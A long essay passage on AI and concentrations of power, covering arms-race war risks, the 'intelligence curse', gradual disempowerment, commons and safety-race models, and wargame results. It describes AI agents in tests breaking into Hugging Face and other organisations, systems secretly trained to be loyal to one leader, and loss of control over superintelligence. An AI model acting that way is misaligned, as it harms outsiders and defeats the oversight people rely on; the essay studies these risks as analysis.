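Many theorists of international relations expect weaker states to combine against a very strong one, or to arm themselves until they catch up, which they call balancing. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would rise to challenge the United States within about two decades of the Soviet collapse. William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that the American lead was so large that challenging it would be ruinously expensive, and that most states feared their neighbours more than a distant superpower. No alliance of major powers formed against the United States in the years that followed, which supports Wohlforth's view, though China later became a serious rival.

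Yet even in a stable unipolar world, dangerous technology was hard to control. In 1998, when the United States had no equal, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons despite American pressure.

Wohlforth's argument also concerns a lead that already exists. An actor that is still trying to become dominant gives its rivals both a reason to resist and time to do it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then takes measures of its own. The reaction to his September essay suggests that this criticism is fair. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which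 Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*, probably added to this distrust.

On chips, Anthropic replies that China put enormous sums into its own industry years before the export controls began, so the controls did not cause that effort. The effort has not closed the gap, either. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, China is trying to balance and so far failing. But a country that can't catch up by making chips may look for some other way to stop the leader.

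### War, loss of control and tyranny

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman begin by assuming, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. They then work out what else would have to be true.

The dominant actor's advantage would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at its enemy's mercy. A nuclear power about to lose this protection would have a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited.

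Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid that danger, and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. China might not notice how close the Americans were, but a project that needs vast data centres is hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could risk pausing for safety. Spying would not remove the danger either, because China would keep up if its spying worked and have more reason to attack if it failed.

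A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a sudden leap in ability makes it more likely. Methods that controlled a weaker system might fail on the new one, and the state would have little time to invent others. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army.

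The last danger they raise is that a country racing to protect democracy could lose its own by winning. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, the few Americans who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country. They might be company executives or security officials. A coup would be much easier than it is now, and voters and Congress would have little chance to prevent one if the project were built quickly and in secret.

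People who favour an American lead reply that a close race is more dangerous. Anthropic argues that when two countries are nearly level, their companies release models without prudent safety measures and their governments are afraid to regulate. It also thinks the United States would get further in safety talks with China if it were well ahead. Both claims are plausible, but they don't remove the risk of attack. If a lead of 12 to 24 months threatened China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to act before the lead grew. If the lead posed no such threat, China could tolerate it, but the United States would not be dominant and could not make China obey its safety rules.

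A second reply is that China will race whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman describe how a cautious state might reason. It believes there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. They think building is a mistake if the two states can lower the 20% by agreeing to hold back.

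They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. They give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to list the column player first in the uneven cases, since otherwise the game wouldn't be a trust dilemma.) Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, so the two states would need little trust to cooperate.

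The result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at 2. Someone who valued it at 9 would hold back only if p were above one half, and someone who valued it above 10 would race even if certain that the other side had stopped. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a higher one. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what winning would be like, which better inspections would not settle.

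People who want an American lead in AI concede much of the concern about tyranny at home. The Decoder reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". In June 2026, Amodei proposed that such weapons should be overseen by courts and legislatures, perhaps with judges able to switch them off, and that governments should never use them against their own citizens. These limits would have to be in force before anyone became dominant, because afterwards the dominant actor could refuse them.

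## The case that a dominant actor would not need the people it rules

Olson's ruler leaves his subjects something even when no law requires it, because he lives on what they produce. If machines produced it instead, he would have less reason to leave his subjects anything. The dominant actor here is a group of people, a firm or a state that controls the most capable AI systems, and the systems obey it. In 2025, several writers argued that such an actor could stop needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and would then have little selfish reason to protect them.

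### The tax example when people produce less

In the earlier example of Olson's theory, a stationary bandit taxed his subjects at 50%, spent 25 on public goods and left them 50. Suppose AI now does much of the work, so that at the same tax rate and with the same public goods, people produce only a share h of what they used to. If G is his spending on public goods, his revenue from them falls from 10√G to 10h√G. An extra unit of spending adds 5h/√G to revenue, so he stops when that equals 1, at G = 25h².

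| Share h | Spending on public goods | Ruler's net take | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 1/10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When h falls to one tenth, spending falls to one hundredth. Each road or court then earns the ruler only a tenth of what it did, so he stops paying for most of them, and people with fewer roads and courts produce even less. Spending falls with the square of h because the invented curve makes potential output rise with the square root of G. If output rose with the fourth root instead, the same fall in h would cut spending to a little under a twentieth. h might never reach zero, since comparative advantage could leave people some paid work even beside machines that do everything better.

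The calculation also assumes that public goods increase only human output, but many would help machines too. A flood wall protects a data centre, and courts that enforce contracts are useful to a firm with no employees. Suppose h is one tenth, but the ruler also owns AI systems that earn him 9√G. His total revenue is 10√G again, so he again spends 25, and his subjects keep 5. That is ten times what they keep in the last row of the table, though still a tenth of what they once had. They would benefit from roads built for the machines, but the ruler would probably cut primary schools, which do nothing for machines.

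This arithmetic does not make the ruler hostile. He would gain less from schooling people, but also less from forcing them to work, and rulers who badly needed workers have often enslaved them or tied them to the land. The danger is that people occupy land and use energy that he might want for something else, and he would lose almost no tax by evicting them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) named this loss of incentive in their essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful actors look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can remove an actor from power by voting or revolt. AI that could do nearly all work would remove the first reason and weaken the second. They expect large firms to hire fewer junior staff at first, then dismiss more senior people, because competitors using cheaper AI would otherwise undercut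 them. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

The model for this argument is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil. Its government can fund itself without a productive population, so it gains less by educating people or letting them build businesses. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

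The best comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource incomes, slightly above $8,000 per person. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had its own autocrat, the same one since that decade. Of every thousand children born in Oman in 1971, 159 died young, but by 2010 only 9 did. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, the number fell from 263 to 109.

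Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. An oil-rich ruler would rather keep the money, but he will pay for clinics if he thinks discontented people could overthrow him. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar. So people could do well even under a ruler who didn't need their taxes, if he had reason to fear them.

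Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler's fear of revolt would protect people if the ruler had advanced AI. Surveillance could find plotters early, autonomous drones could defeat an uprising, and the ruler could later withdraw any concessions. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish government that depends on it some reason to prepare its people for other work, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. A ruler who depended on AI would lack that reason because AI would not run out.

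Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth over $24 trillion and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they give no ruler an income, and the country's long wars would probably have kept it poor anyway.

Drago and Laine also suggest treating the sources of government revenue as a warning sign. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. If governments came to depend on AI companies as much as Norway depends on oil (about 30% of revenue) or Saudi Arabia does (75%), Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. Yet Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, hardly more than Norway's share from oil, and Norwegians live far better. The measure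 may show that a government could neglect its people and still fund itself, but not whether it will.

### Taxes when wages shrink

How much a government could still collect from workers is a question in public finance. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a limit. Let s be the share of national income that goes to workers, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their working hours when taxes take more of their pay. The most a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

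s / (1 + εs)

This limit approaches zero as s, workers' share of output, does. The limits calculated here assume ε = 0.5 for illustration. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century. At that share, the limit is 46% of output, reached with a wage tax of 77%. If workers' share fell to 10%, the limit would be 9.5%. American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes of all kinds, and a tax on wages alone could not raise that much once workers' share fell below about 29%.

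But workers' share of output can fall while their total wages rise. If output grew tenfold while their share dropped from 60% to 10%, the most that a government could raise from wages would grow by about two-thirds. Korinek and Lockwood note that total wages could go either way. The total matters for Olson's argument because his ruler compares the cost of a school with the tax it will bring in, and keeps the school if it pays for itself, however small that tax is compared with his income from AI. He would close it only if graduates earned less in absolute terms, or if he were short of money and could earn more by spending it on data centres. Workers' share matters more for their bargaining power, since a ruler can ignore a strike by people who produce a tiny part of his income.

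A government that wanted to support its people could still raise the money. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption, and estimate that a 37.5% rate could replace all present American taxes. If AI systems later used most resources for purposes other than human consumption, the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best rate for that tax is about 4%.

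This would keep a well-meaning government solvent, but it wouldn't give a selfish one a reason to be generous. If the state gave £100 to someone with no other income and taxed spending at 37.5%, it would get back about £27, so Olson's ruler would lose money on every payment.

In 2026, people still do most of the paid work in every large economy, so nobody has seen how a government behaves when it doesn't need workers. Oil states are the closest example, and even they need soldiers and officials.

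### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without people. People visibly steer them by voting and boycotting, but the need for human labour also gives people influence, which is easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Governments built schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and capable soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan who invested in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations.

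If AI did the work better, each firm or ministry would have its own reason to hand over more of it. The companies that profited could then spend their profits influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop. People might become richer while losing their say over what the economy produced, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is growing.

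Several rival states could also each stop needing their people, even if no actor became dominant. Leaving would then help people less than it does now, because a country that doesn't need its own workers has little reason to admit workers fleeing a bad government elsewhere. So the argument removes Olson's main reason for expecting a dominant actor to treat people decently, but it doesn't show that people would be better off under several rival states.

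In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar outcome as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but catastrophic. He identifies three "amplifiers" that could turn ordinary job losses into something much worse.

One route to dominance is economic concentration. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and give them money and protection. The companies buy up energy suppliers and other industries until they control much of the economy. They could then shut down much of a foreign country's economy, as a general strike does, by cutting off its access to AI.

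Mutual dependence between classes could also end. Carvalho compares a future elite with a feudal lord, who was powerful and often brutal but needed peasants to grow his food and a blacksmith to make his tools. He imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays several kinds of tax and hires cooks and gardeners. With capable robots, it could convert the factory to build its own robot servants and farm workers. It would then need few employees or customers, and the state would have no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho thinks such families would have no reason to support a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and might stop feeling part of the same society as other people.

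The remaining amplifier is a collapse in human productivity. People who expect AI to outdo them may stop learning difficult skills, and the young would have fewer successful workers to learn from. In the tax example, h could start to fall before AI was able to do the work.

Concentration depends on the leading companies keeping their advantage. Carvalho thought DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, had made it more likely that anyone would be able to run advanced AI. But he says the other two amplifiers do not depend on this advantage. Owners of many competing AI systems could all stop needing employees.

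*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. That is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their jobs could still vote to slow AI down or tax its owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that company money will weaken this resistance, but it doesn't show that the money would succeed in a working democracy.

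### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Unlike the ruler in the tax model, real rulers need people to fight for them and carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence too. It covers coups by heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies, including in established democracies.

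In the past, new weapons changed how many people a ruler needed. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine repeat an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues (2024). Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron weapons later let rulers arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. An army of robots would reverse that change, and the ruler would not need even a small elite to fight.

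Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all ten go along with it is about 11%. Ten copies of one AI system might all make the same decision, so persuading one could be enough. The plotter might not have to persuade any of them if someone had trained the system to obey him.

Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A president could demand, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, without anyone having settled what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could have its systems secretly train their successors to be loyal to him, and the army might then use some of those successors. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could also hack into military systems.

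A coup could succeed even if robots made up only part of the army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. After seizing power, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers and, eventually, the supporters who had helped in the coup.

Some governments already use AI against unrest. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues (2023), who found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped to quell unrest. But people still have to make the arrests. Forethought said in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than anything then available. AI has improved a great deal since, but no country has replaced its soldiers with robots.

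The report also applies to plans for a single national AI project, which many advocates of an American lead would accept. Forethought agrees that a single project might reduce racing and keep the technology more secure. But it would also put the best AI in fewer hands, and if all military systems came from one source, they could share a hidden loyalty.

### What might still protect people

Norway shows that a government with a large resource income can treat its people very well. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply in *The Intelligence Curse* that Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is much more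 encouraging for today's democracies than for other countries. Norway is also only a partial test of how a government would treat people it didn't need, since about 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still relies on people to staff its army and civil service.

Researchers also disagree about whether resources harm democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in too many other ways, so oil states might have been autocratic for reasons that predated the oil. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic over time as it relied more on resources. In general, they found no such effect.

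Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross disagreed in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil wealth did make a move to democracy less likely after governments took control of oil in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A government that got little revenue from AI companies would still need its taxpayers, though it might also be too weak to control the companies.

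People could also share in the wealth as owners. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public funds that invest in AI and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in AI companies. Owners would receive an income even if nobody wanted to hire them. But a share is a legal claim, and a fully dominant actor could ignore the courts that enforce it.

The owners would be in a weaker position than the mill owner in Olson's theory. A patient ruler spares the mill because he wants people to keep building and running mills. A data centre run by AI systems would keep earning after he seized it. He might hold back if he needed private investors to build the next one, but an actor that already controlled most AI would hardly need them. Wide ownership would do more good earlier, while courts and elections still existed, because it would give millions of people a reason to oppose a seizure.

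A more hopeful reply is that the ruler could easily afford to be generous. If the economy became a hundred times larger, 1% of output would be enough to give everyone today's average income. Rich countries already give some aid to foreigners, who mostly can't vote for them or pay them taxes, though it is well under 1% of national income. Even a ruler that stingy might do a lot of good, since a third of 1% of the larger economy would equal a third of everything the world now produces.

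That might not buy much if AI had made land and energy very expensive. Even if supporting people were cheap, a ruler might not do it. Equatorial Guinea had enough oil money to save many more of its children, but its president did not spend it on them.

Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that didn't. A dominant actor would have no rivals, so it could pay for a basic income without this risk if it wanted to. But the income would last only as long as the ruler's goodwill, and Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people would have no recourse if such an actor were corrupt or if power later passed to someone who was.

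The remaining option is to constrain rulers while they still need people. Forethought recommends AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent auditors who look for hidden loyalties, and several suppliers of military AI, so that no single company could control the whole army. It also says no one person should be able to command enough autonomous weapons to take over. It suggests leaving the response to domestic uprisings to human soldiers, so that they could still refuse orders.

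These rules would be hard to write. An AI system that always obeyed the president, or a committee of judges, could carry out a coup for them. If the system used its own judgement instead, a clever lawyer might mislead it with an argument.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, though some would be beyond any one person's control. It thinks leaders have good reason to accept safeguards if they don't know who will end up with the most power. In Olson's account, English factions accepted limits on power after 1689 for much the same reason. A leader who already expects to win has much less reason to accept safeguards.

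## The case that rivals over-exploit what they share and one takes over

One AI actor could become dominant through rivalry over shared resources, in which the rivals take too much until one drives out or absorbs the rest. The rivals are mainly AI companies, and sometimes the states behind them.

This account claims that rivals over-exploit what they share, and that this over-exploitation leaves one of them in charge. Simple mathematics supports the first claim much more strongly than the second.

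### Why rivals take too much

Suppose n herders share a pasture, and each decides how many cows to graze. Herd size is scaled so that a total of 1 would eat the pasture bare and make every cow worthless. If the total is X, each unit of cattle is worth 1 − X, so a herder who grazes x units earns x(1 − X).

A herder who grazes x units of cattle earns 1 − X for each small unit he adds, where X is the total grazed by all n herders, but each added unit also lowers the value of the rest of his herd by x. He stops adding cattle when the gain equals the loss, so x = 1 − X. All the herders reason the same way, so X = nx and each grazes 1/(n+1). A unit of cattle is then also worth 1/(n+1), so each herder earns 1/(n+1)².

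| Herders | Total herd | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Four herders together earn 36% less than one herder would earn alone. They know exactly what is happening to the pasture, but each counts only the harm to his own cows. As the number of herders grows, their combined income falls towards zero.

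The result depends on the herders sharing one unfenced pasture. If rival rulers each held a separate territory and people could move between territories, rivalry might make the rulers take less, as Thompson argues. The herders could also agree to limit their herds, but the example assumes that each chooses alone.

### Why they might not merge

The first two of the four herders to merge would lose by it, even though a single herder would earn more than all four together. Before the merger, the two earn 0.08 between them. Afterwards there are three herds on the pasture, and the merged pair earns 0.0625.

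The merged pair cuts its combined herd from 0.4 to 0.25 because each partner now cares about the other's cows. This leaves more pasture for the two outsiders, who each expand from 0.2 to 0.25. The pair loses income as a result, while each outsider's income rises from 0.04 to 0.0625. Even if three of the four herders merged, their joint income would fall from 0.12 to 0.111. A merger between two herders raises their joint income only when there are no others.

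*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) describes the same effect among companies that sell the same product, where each company's sales lower the price for all of them. An earlier version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), shows that in the simplest case a merger always loses money if fewer than 80% of the companies join. The economists first noticed the effect in a computer model of the world oil market.

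They also explain how a merger might still pay. Managers clever enough to arrange one may foresee that their rivals will expand, and so decide not to cut back. A merger can also save fixed costs, which a company pays however much it produces. If each herder had to maintain a barn, and the merged pair needed only one, merging would pay when a barn cost more than 0.0175, or 44% of what each herder earned before paying for it. AI companies spend so much on training models that some mergers might pay for this reason. But the companies would then be merging to save training costs, which they would have reason to do even if they shared nothing.

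### How one taker could still emerge

A herder could drive the others out by force. If one of four expels a rival, his income rises by 0.0225, but so do the incomes of the two bystanders. Each herder would therefore prefer that someone else did the fighting, and the contest could stall while several rivals remain. The gain grows as rivals leave. Expelling one of two remaining rivals raises a herder's income by 0.049, and expelling the last raises it by 0.139, with no bystander left to benefit.

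Whether one rival takes over depends largely on how decisive fighting is. Suppose one side spends twice as much on fighting as the other. If each side's winnings are proportional to the square root of its spending, the bigger spender gets 59%. If they are proportional to the cube, it gets 89% and can use the winnings to fight again. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concludes that rivals can live without a ruler only if extra fighting brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise their arrangement may give way to a hierarchy, or to disorder with nobody in charge.

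Exhaustion connects over-exploitation to concentration more directly. Suppose each herder needs to earn 0.05 to stay in business. Four herders who earn 0.04 each can't all survive, so one fails, and the remaining three earn 0.0625 each. Had the four limited their total herd to 0.5, each would have earned 0.0625 and nobody would have failed, so over-exploitation did remove a rival. But the process stops at three. It would continue until one herder was left only if each needed more than 0.111 to stay in business.

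The remaining routes involve the state. A court might give one herder the legal right to exclude the others, or the government might seize the pasture. If the government seized it, rivalry would have led to control by a single party, but that party would not be one of the original herders.

Rivalry can also remain wasteful indefinitely without any rival taking over. Konrad and Skaperdas find that lords who compete to sell protection typically use up everything that collective protection saves, and the population can end up worse off than with no state, while several lords still remain. Levine and Modica's *Survival of the Weakest* models societies in conflict. One possible outcome is a single extractive power, but the others are balances of power.

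In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the leading American AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, whose war might end when one of them wins. He wonders whether Anthropic's Dario Amodei could be the Michael Corleone of the story. Yet by Ferguson's own account, the real mafia wars lasted until the trials of the mid-1980s, when the government broke up the families' governing commission. He also reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, and thinks OpenAI may already have done so. A company will struggle to defeat its rivals if they can match its models that quickly.

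### The open web

AI companies train language models largely on text that other people have put on the web. Copying text doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass, so if ten companies copy an encyclopedia article, an eleventh can still read it.

But the computers that deliver the article have limited capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025) that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth mainly to crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and said many were gathering material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. A company that crawled more slowly would bear all the disadvantage of collecting less, but would barely reduce the load on the foundation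 if the others carried on.

Companies can also use up people's willingness to publish. Many sites depend on visitors for donations, advertising income or new contributors, and people may have no reason to visit if a chatbot has already answered their question. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, estimated that in July 2025 Anthropic crawled roughly 38,000 pages for every visitor it sent back.

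Contributors have been leaving too. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). Activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. People were probably asking ChatGPT instead, so more restrained crawling would not have prevented the fall. The fall still leaves AI companies with fewer new answers to train on.

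Site owners have responded by restricting crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within about a year, new restrictions covered roughly 5% of its text and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. These restrictions were requests that crawlers could ignore, but in July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

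A company that is shut out of a source of data may be able to pay for access. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers of its paid service for heavy users. Getting data without permission can also be expensive. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors the same month, but few universities or start-ups could have afforded that settlement.

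Licences therefore work somewhat like the cost of staying in business in the herding example, and may eliminate the poorest companies. Companies that copied the web while it was open have a further advantage over newcomers. But a publisher can sell the same text to several buyers and usually has good reason to, so paid access seems more likely to leave a handful of rich companies than one. These companies could also train on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Ferguson thinks this is now the only way to keep increasing the supply of training data.

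### The margin of safety and public trust

AI companies also share a margin of safety, meaning the amount of error the world can absorb before a catastrophe. A company that skips a safety test releases its product sooner, but other people may suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong. This margin resembles the pasture more closely than text does, because when one company takes risks, the others have less room for mistakes.

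Some of these mistakes have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency. Hugging Face and the other victims gained nothing from the tests but had to deal with the consequences. These incidents don't show that competition caused the mistakes, because a company with no rivals could make them too.

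Public trust is also partly shared. Someone frightened by one company's accident may oppose another company's data centre. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated, and a count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Many of these opponents probably worried about electricity bills or jobs rather than accidents. A company with a good safety record might also keep some trust when its rivals lost theirs, which gives it a reason to be careful that the herders lack. If the public lost trust in the whole industry, the likely result would be government control, which could leave every company in business.

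### The race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

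Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that differences in ability matter more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

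s = µ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, unless µ is high enough for all of them to be fully safe.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The percentages below come from the paper's formulas, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
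|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take every precaution if it is far ahead, but takes hardly any if a rival is close behind. This supports the argument that a country with a large lead could be careful without losing the race. When nobody knows who is ahead, teams skip fewer precautions because they can't tell whether skipping one would win the race.

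Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Adding teams can lower the risk too. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

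Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. When there are five teams and none knows its own or any other team's capability, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Merging raises the same problem the herders faced, since teams that stayed out would share in the extra safety.

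The model explains well how rivals might use up a shared margin of safety. It cannot show that rivalry produces a dominant actor, because it assumes that one team wins and that winning is worth a great deal. If several teams could finish within weeks of each other and all stay in business, coming first would be worth less, and teams would have less to gain from neglecting safety.

### The Intelligence Rising games

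People who have acted out such a race in the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising* often finished it together. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and try to develop AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. On each turn they choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

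The players treated safety much as the herders treat their shared grass. Players in company roles urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it in their own research, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to delay to the team about to deploy the most advanced AI. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

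Often, however, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Theft helped teams that were behind catch up, because the side that led in research was often not the side that led in hacking. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. When teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret.

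Governments also took more control towards the end. The Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the American government more often formed a partnership in which the company still made the final decision about deployment. So a race between companies tended to become a race between two states, and companies disappeared without any one actor becoming dominant.

These games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The facilitators who drew the lessons had also designed the game and decided how actions turned out, and they had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave teams separate victory conditions and a limited number of turns, which probably encouraged a rush at the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories. Still, the players' refusal to delay is hard to blame on ignorance, since they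 knew the dangers and were explicitly offered the choice.

### What might let one AI company pull away

If over-exploitation alone doesn't leave one actor in charge, something else has to give the leader a growing advantage. Writers on AI have proposed three such mechanisms, any of which could be operating before it showed up in data on market shares or computing power.

Economies of scale are the most familiar reason one company might take over. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so a company with more customers can spread that cost further and spend more on the next model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that talented researchers want to work with other talented researchers. In 2019, this seemed to favour DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but OpenAI and Anthropic then became serious competitors. Both needed partnerships with much larger companies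 to pay for computing power. Scale may therefore prevent most companies from competing but still leave more than one that can.

The second mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one. Amodei's hope for a durable American lead relies on a similar idea.

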